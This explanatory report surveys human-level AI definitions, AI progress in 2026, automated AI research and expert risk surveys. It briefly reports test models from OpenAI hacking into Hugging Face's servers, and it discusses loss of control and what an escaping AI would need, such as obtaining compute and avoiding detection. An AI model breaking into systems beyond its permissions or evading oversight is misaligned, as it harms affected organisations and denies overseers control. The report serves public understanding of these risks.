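# Human-level AI and safety: why it matters, which risks experts cite, and how those risks bear on timelines

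## What do "human-level AI" and "AI safety" mean?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers have never agreed on a precise test for it. Many researchers and most AI companies call roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes as "loosely defined".

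AI safety is the effort to keep AI from causing serious harm. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts' poll of 2,778 AI researchers, defines AI safety research as any AI-related research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable. The examples it gave respondents include making a model's inner workings easier to understand, finding and reducing bias, policy research, and work on long-term risks to human existence. This definition covers both checking hiring software for bias and trying to prevent human extinction, so a researcher who wants more AI safety research may have either in mind.

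### How a present-day AI model works

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, or weight, and together the weights determine what the model produces. An algorithm sets the weights, rather than a programmer, by measuring the model's errors on examples and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors.

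*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the main stages of training a model. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may come from people who rate the answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a computer that checks them. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This uses more computing power for each question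 but gives much better results on hard problems.

Many safety worries begin at the reward stage. Developers can reward only what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviours that training produces. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for model behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers, its users or society intend.

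A chatbot produces an answer and then waits for the next message. Developers turn the same model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and feeds the result of each action back into the model. An agent asked to repair a faulty program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's mistake does no damage until somebody acts on the answer, but an agent can do damage directly, for example by deleting a file, before anyone notices the mistake.

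### Three definitions of human level

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined, and much of the survey evidence uses one of three definitions. Two come from the AI Impacts surveys. The full write-up of the 2023 survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about full automation of labour, the point at which the same is true of every occupation. The third definition, which is more recent and leaves out physical work, appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters.

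| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | Every task, better than human workers | Every occupation, better than human workers | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a professional at the 90th percentile |
| Physical work | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
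| Cost | Below that of human workers | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human labour |
| Availability | Must be feasible; nobody need use it | Must be feasible; nobody need use it | Must be on sale |

Nursing shows how much these definitions can differ. A hospital nurse keeps records, checks doses, notices when a patient's readings are drifting and explains medicines to the family, but also puts in drips, dresses wounds and lifts people out of bed. If software with no body did all the record-keeping and judgement better than nine nurses in ten, at twice the cost of a nurse's time, nursing would not stop it from counting as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. That definition excludes physical occupations, which arguably include nursing, and the price is within its limit. The software would not count as HLMI, because it cannot put in drips and it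 costs more than a nurse.

Cheap robots could then be added, one to place drips, another to lift patients, until some machine beat the nurse at each task on the list. For nursing, that would be HLMI. Whether it would also automate the occupation depends on whether the machines could run a shift together, with eight patients to watch and two alarms sounding at once. One could fairly object that choosing which alarm to answer first is just another task. Grace and colleagues lean toward that view, as they think reaching HLMI seems either to imply full automation of labour or to come close to it. Both of their definitions also ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage (their example is serving on a jury), so a patient's preference for a human nurse would not stop machines from meeting either definition.

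The researchers surveyed evidently saw a large difference, because their combined forecasts put full automation about seventy years after HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers that used the same definition of HLMI, also found much later dates for full automation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that the full-automation question followed a series about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to ignore adoption.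 Whichever explanation is right, readers can learn little from a date for "human-level AI" unless they know which question produced it.

### What AI can do in December 2026

AI models now perform at the top level in some intellectual fields. In mathematics and programming, their results include a gold-medal performance at the world finals of the main university programming contest, computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and a reported formalisation, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. They also handle longer tasks than they did a year ago. Bengio and colleagues report that in late 2025, agents completed software tasks that take a human expert half an hour about 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached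 the same success rate on tasks of three hours and six minutes, and newer models have followed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that tests built to stay difficult for years now stop being useful within months, as models reach the top of the scale.

These abilities are very uneven. The mathematical results above come from the introduction to *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test built by Google researchers. Its 544 questions are easy to explain and need no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model got all four right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.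 On this measure, the top five averaged 85.8%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 reached 18.6%.

Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning does little to fix them. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its sixteen-answer score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on visual ones. The human testers showed roughly the opposite pattern on the candidate questions, doing best on the visual ones and worst on those that needed calculation or logic, where models do well.

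The test makes failure look more common than it is in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. The human testers worked with pen and paper, usually for about a minute, and got 90.8% of the final questions right, which is below the single-try score of the leading models. Each tester answered only one question from a group, and only once, so nobody knows how a person would score on sixteen answers in a row. Still, a model that helps make progress on a famous mathematical problem but miscounts mugs has a mix of abilities not found in any human worker. HLMI requires ability at every task, so miscounting mugs would be enough to disqualify the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows exceptions for one task in ten, so this failure might not disqualify it.

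### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI by where the harm comes from. The first class is malicious use, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

The second class is malfunctions, in which the system fails to do what its developer or user intended. Most are mundane, such as an invented citation, faulty code or bad medical advice. In a more serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to ABC News, some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand. Malfunctions also include loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for cases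 in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, so it does not cover a break-in that the developer can halt.

The third class, systemic risk, needs neither a villain nor a disobedient machine. The harm comes from wide use of AI, or from competition over it. In one study that the report cites, and that the legal blog Inside Privacy picks out in its summary, clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopies was 6% lower after they had worked with AI assistance for several months. The AI had done its job, and the doctors' own skill seems to have weakened. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most general models.)

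The classes overlap. Someone could deliberately build an AI system to escape control, which would be both malicious use and loss of control. People could also hand over so many decisions to well-behaved systems that they keep little control themselves. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control and treat similar cases as systemic risks. Each class includes harms ranging from trivial to disastrous.

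A catastrophe is harm above a threshold set by each study, such as one million deaths or the death of a tenth of the world's population. An existential risk threatens the whole human future. AI Impacts asked its respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An engineered disease that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe by almost any threshold, but it need not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. A world in which AI systems permanently held all the power while people lived in comfort would fit the wording about disempowerment, even though it might involve no deaths. Estimates of catastrophic and existential risk therefore measure different things.

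### Where the worry came from

The fear that machines might escape human control is as old as the field. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, predicted in 1951 that intelligent machines would eventually take control, and pointed to Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*, which had imagined the same thing. Less than a decade later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned, according to ABC News, that such machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that progress could be rapid, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still.

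For decades these were mostly the concerns of a few theorists. They reached a wide public in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, through two open letters, which Grace and colleagues mention as background to their survey. The first, from the Future of Life Institute, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The second, from the Center for AI Safety, was a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then building the most capable models.

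## Why would reaching human level make AI more dangerous?

People already misuse AI, and AI systems already malfunction, although none of them has reached human level. The case that the danger would rise sharply at human level rests on five claims:

1. Employers and governments would use such systems widely, because they would cost less than people.
2. Developers could make many copies of a system and run them faster than people work.
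3. The systems could do AI research, so progress would continue past human level.
4. Developers cannot yet verify what a trained system is pursuing.
5. Some failures would be permanent.

Copying and automated research are reasons to expect AI's abilities to grow greatly and quickly. Because its goals are unverified, AI might use some of this ability against people even if nobody wishes them harm. Even if developers could read a system's goals perfectly, it would still be dangerous in the hands of someone with bad goals. If no failure were permanent, though, human-level AI would be more like aviation, which had terrible accidents and became safer as engineers studied them.

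### Cheap, fast and easy to copy

The claim about cost is partly true by definition, since HLMI must be cheaper than human workers. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it may cost more than human workers, in which case it would presumably spread more slowly.

Current spending suggests that the most capable systems may be expensive at first. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), a study of how the company's own researchers use AI agents, puts the median researcher's use at $2,400 a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the bill can reach $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year on top of the researcher's salary, though OpenAI's own costs are probably below list price. A company will pay this much only to replace or speed up very expensive labour, such as AI research. A former researcher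 at a leading AI company, one of 25 people interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), guessed that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

The claim about copying is better supported. Training a second human expert takes as many years as training the first, but running a second copy of a trained model requires only more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a company runs 100,000 copies of a human-level system at five times human speed. Running 168 hours a week instead of an employee's 40 multiplies their output by another 4.2. The copies therefore do the work of 100,000 × 5 × 4.2 = 2.1 million people.

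That figure measures hours of labour, and results would grow by less. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. Speed avoids this problem, because a single fast worker has nobody to coordinate with. In the illustration, each copy works 21 times as fast as an employee, so a year's work takes about two and a half weeks. The speedup applies only to work that does not have to wait for anything, and a clinical trial or a growing crop would take as long as before. Chips also limit the number of copies, and all the copies share the same flaws, so if an attacker can exploit a weakness in one, the other 99,999 have it too.

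### How AI could speed up AI research

I. J. Good made an argument in 1965 about machines that design better machines. Tom Davidson, who builds mathematical models of this feedback loop, has since described it in more detail. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better AI. The question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when computing power stays the same.

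Experiments are the most obvious place for it to weaken. A researcher with an idea for training models more efficiently can seldom tell whether it works without testing it. The usual test is to train one model with the change and one without, which can occupy a large number of chips for days. If a company gains ten times as many researchers but no more chips, it has ten times as many ideas to test on the same chips. Researchers with good judgement need fewer experiments because they pick more informative ones. Small-scale tests also help, but Davidson warns that some improvements may appear only at larger scales of training, where small tests would miss them.

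Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 11 named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from deciding what is worth trying, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad, since AI can produce any number of them. Ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, in which case the loop would need more and more labour to keep its pace.

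Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even without runaway growth. Davidson sees the recent evidence as strong on whether AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate on whether progress would then accelerate to superintelligence.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Most of that evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

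METR tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain.

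The estimate depends on the method. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone would also fit a less dramatic reading, in which there was a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared and the pace was the same before and after it. The scores of internal models count against that reading.

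A bigger problem is that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the claim that progress sped up, but they have to take METR's word that AI was the main cause.

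Cotra reasons that if AI did roughly double the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

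Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling that rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. After some months at the faster pace, the easy discoveries have been made, which raises the labour needed to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

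The agreement between those two numbers is weaker support than it looks, because one comes from a very simple model and the other from people's impressions of their own productivity. A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to take over at least 90% of a researcher's job, even if it did that part instantly, because the rest would still take as long as before. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". If the tenfold figure is right, the work that still depends on people must take up very little of their time.

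Some economists hold that extra labour achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. Davidson's narrower conclusion is that the strict version of this view looks wrong, because progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled while labour has grown faster and computing power has not. This inference depends on METR's judgement that AI was the main cause. Computing power could still become the limit later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

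OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, so the 46% figure is weak evidence of the share of all research that AI could do.

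METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of human work to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this result more reliable than asking people how much AI helps them. But the pilot used a single task with a numerical target, the kind of work AI does best, and had no group working without AI.

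Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose goals. Anthropic regards this weakness in choosing goals as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor without help.

Many researchers were worried about automated AI research before any of these results existed. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them ranked it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would make every other risk worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models."

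The 20 out of 25 does not represent the whole field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and asked participants to suggest others who had thought hard about the subject. Their account of the disagreement is more useful than the count. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People in the companies said that they had watched one sceptical argument after another fail, and sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

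### Unverified goals and permanent failures

Developers can test how a model behaves, but they cannot yet directly inspect what goals it is pursuing. Training may have taught it goals slightly different from the ones they intended, so good behaviour in tests is only indirect evidence of what the model will do with more power or in a new situation.

Human-level AI is harder to check because people check work by understanding it. A senior programmer can read a junior's code and see what it does. If an AI system writes better code than the senior programmer, and 21 times as fast, the reviewer must either sample a small part of the output or rely on another AI system to check it. Measuring what models can do is easier than measuring what they pursue, but even measuring capabilities is becoming difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities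 are improving rapidly*.

None of this shows that any particular system has bad goals. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Early in November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably already crossed that threshold.

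The claim about permanent failures has the least direct evidence, since no AI failure so far has been both catastrophic and irreversible. The argument is that engineers can study a crashed aircraft and change the next one, but extinction would leave nobody to make changes, and people who had permanently lost power to AI systems could not regain it through votes or orders. Smaller events can also be hard to reverse. For example, if thieves publish a copy of a powerful model, its developer cannot recall it.

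Rapid progress makes the problem worse because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. In 17 of the 25 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. A mistake that regulators could fix within two years may do lasting damage if the technology goes through several generations in that time.

### AI as a normal technology

The main rival view accepts much of this but disputes the pace. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and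 perhaps superintelligent, which they find in both hopeful and frightening visions of the future.

Their argument depends on the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability affecting society. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to adopt it are separate steps, and each takes time. A hospital that buys a system able to read scans still has to connect it to its records, settle who is liable for errors, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. A better model does little to speed up most of that work. If the same is true across the economy, AI will transform society over decades, and people will have time to notice problems and respond.

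In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position after a year of rapid progress. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They still expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They see institutions as a source of stability, though in need of serious reform. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what people intend, as only one of many defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. They contrast their position with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome every bottleneck, which they say many heads of AI companies express.

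Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, takes up Kapoor and colleagues' example from medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and Kapoor and colleagues ask whether people could redesign the trials so that patients benefit sooner. This raises a difficulty for their view, because bottlenecks protect society from rapid change only while they last, and the promise of large benefits gives everyone a reason to remove them.

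Another reply is that AI can often cause harm without being widely adopted. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without the hospital's approval, whereas a drug must pass a trial before it helps anyone. This reply is strong for misuse and for systems that escape control, but weak for harms that come from wide use, which would build up slowly.

The other reply is that AI research has fewer bottlenecks than almost any other work. A company can start using a new model to build the next one the same day, without having to persuade an outside customer. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. (The abstract gives a higher count, with 17 of the 25 participants expecting such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.)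 A system kept for internal use could become far more capable before most institutions encountered it.

Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may not carry over to messier work. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's figures fit both views equally well, because the pace of progress on benchmarks can double while change everywhere else stays slow.

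The dispute is therefore mainly about whether automated research will carry AI well past human level. A system about as capable as a person needs institutions to give it access, money and authority, much as a new employee does, so slow institutions would restrain it. A system far more capable than any person might find ways around those institutions, or persuade people to drop the restraints. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that even superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks, so settling the question about research would narrow the argument a great deal but not end it. In *When AI Builds AI*, which presents the findings of a workshop on automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe a similar division. Some observers see today's research tools as a sign that full automation and rapid acceleration are coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing tools.

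Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a different criticism in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They trace the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", and call it a scandal that the idea still shapes discussion. But the idea's origin is a poor guide to whether it is true, and Good's argument shows that it is older than they suggest. They also argue that AGI would not bring a truly post-human bureaucracy, a claim about institutions that puts them close to Narayanan and Kapoor.

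### Dangerous abilities can arrive first

Machines will have a dangerous ability once they can do the few tasks it requires, even if they can't yet do every task that HLMI requires. If people can do those few tasks, machines will be able to do them by the time HLMI exists. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, some dangerous abilities will probably come years earlier.

Hacking is an example. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 could not have done a nurse's or a plumber's job. Computer security suits AI for the same reasons that programming does. The work is entirely digital, and a program can immediately check whether an attack succeeded, which provides a clear reward signal for training.

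AI research has some of the same advantages, so the feedback loop could begin before AI reaches human level in general. AI research needs no robots, and many experiments produce a number that shows whether an idea worked. According to Anthropic, on a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. If METR is right, AI has already sped up research at one company, though it still cannot do the most important parts alone.

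Other dangers require a wider range of abilities. To stay out of human control for long, a system would have to obtain computing power, avoid detection and recover from setbacks over weeks or months, and a serious weakness in any of these could expose it. A model that excels at one step but fails at the next is therefore less likely to stay out of control than its best scores suggest. The same model may already be dangerous if used by someone who wants to do harm, because that person can supply the abilities it lacks.

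## Which risks do experts cite most often?

Experts most often cite deliberate misuse, in which people use AI to build weapons, break into computers or spread propaganda. It came first in two large recent studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk to pick up to three top concerns from a list of 24, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) asked thousands of AI researchers for their biggest worry, and 10.6% of those who answered described malicious use.

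The ranking below first place depends on which experts respond and what they are asked. When experts list their worries, misalignment and loss of control fall outside the leading group. But when specialists estimated the chance that misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, their average was about 17%, not far below their figures for the risks they ranked highest.

| Study and question | Who answered | What came first | Misalignment, control and extinction |
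|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues: how severe will each risk be by 2030? | Between 34 and 163 specialists for each risk, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, tied | Outside the top five |
| Saeri and colleagues: which three risks concern you most? | The whole panel, late 2025 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% | Outside the top five |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: what one thing worries you most? | 3,718 AI researchers, mid-2024 | Malicious use, 10.6% | Alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
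| O'Donovan and colleagues: which harms on this list could AI cause? | The same pool of researchers, mid-2024 | Disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime | Outside the top three |

### How 272 specialists rated the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Panelists needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The 24 risks include biased decisions, loss of privacy, environmental damage and misalignment.

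Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm to show how bad they expected it to be over the next five years. The middle level, "substantial", covers up to 99 deaths, and the next, "severe", covers up to a million. "Catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

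They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5, plus misalignment for comparison.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
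|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe haste in an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |
| Misalignment | No higher than 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The chances of catastrophe differ more but are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics.

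The experts gave false information almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe. They must therefore have put more of their points for false information on the middle levels of severity. They expected it to do a lot of damage fairly reliably, whereas dangerous capabilities might do less damage or a huge amount. Based on this study, a government that wants to reduce ordinary harm could choose different priorities from one that wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

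Unlike false information, misalignment is outside the top five risks for average severity, but experts gave it an average 17% chance of catastrophe, about the same as competitive dynamics. It was also one of the risks on which the panel disagreed most. Some experts thought it implausible with current AI designs because they believed a model has no goals of its own and only reflects human values. Others thought it unlikely but said it could unfold very quickly. The 17% average could therefore combine estimates close to zero from one group with much higher estimates from another.

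Mitigation lowered the expected severity of all 24 risks and roughly halved the chance of catastrophe for several of the worst. The largest proportional drop was for competitive dynamics, from 16.6% to 7%. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Environmental harm and weapons were both at 12%, though only 34 experts listed environmental harm as one of their subjects.

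The size of each fall is a poor measure of how well safeguards work. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing law. Risks that started higher also had more room to fall.

### What the catastrophe figures can bear

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A series of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

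The financial and human thresholds are also far apart. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to more than $10 trillion, or over a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

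Forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold, which defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, produced much lower estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The gap comes partly from the stricter definition and partly from who made the estimates. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and they rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues note that in long-range forecasting, subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

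The 18 figures also cannot be added together, because one event could fall under several headings. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid might count as a cyberattack, a dangerous capability and a failure of governance.

Given these problems, comparing the risks is more useful than relying on any single percentage. The comparison is still imperfect because a different group of experts rated each risk. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study privacy, weapons will look worse for that reason alone.

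### Why "dangerous capabilities" overlaps with misuse and misalignment

Most of the 24 risks are causes or kinds of harm. "Dangerous capabilities" instead refers to what an AI system can do, such as deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy itself to other machines. These abilities could lead to harm in several ways.

Saeri and colleagues use the category of dangerous capabilities for harm that could arise through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it overlaps with other categories. Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs hospitals. If a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital and demand a ransom, the harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks. If the model attacks the hospital while pursuing a goal nobody gave it, the harm belongs under misalignment. A developer might also run it on the wrong network by accident. All three cases would also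 count as dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in two categories.

The definition of misalignment also overlaps with the dangerous capabilities category, because it includes AI that uses "dangerous capabilities such as manipulation, deception, or situational awareness" to seek power. An expert whose greatest fear was AI escaping human control could reasonably have picked either category as a top concern. Nobody can tell how many of the 21.6% of the panel who picked dangerous capabilities had misalignment in mind. Misalignment's place outside the top five is therefore weak evidence that specialists are unconcerned about it.

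The overlap also affects misuse. Some of the experts who chose dangerous capabilities were presumably thinking of terrorists or hostile states, so the 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks may understate how many put deliberate harm among their top three.

### What AI researchers wrote when they could name one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers, whether or not they study AI's risks. They emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers since 2020 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys from June and July 2024. The response rate was 7.6%, so self-selection could have a large effect on the results, though the rate is similar to that of a comparable survey of AI scientists.

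One open-ended question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three labels per answer. Malicious use had 10.6%, other misuse 9.9%, misinformation 8.8% and the impact on jobs 7.1%. Hype had 5.1%. Alignment and control, privacy, and worries about regulation each had 4.0%, and existential risk had 3.4%.

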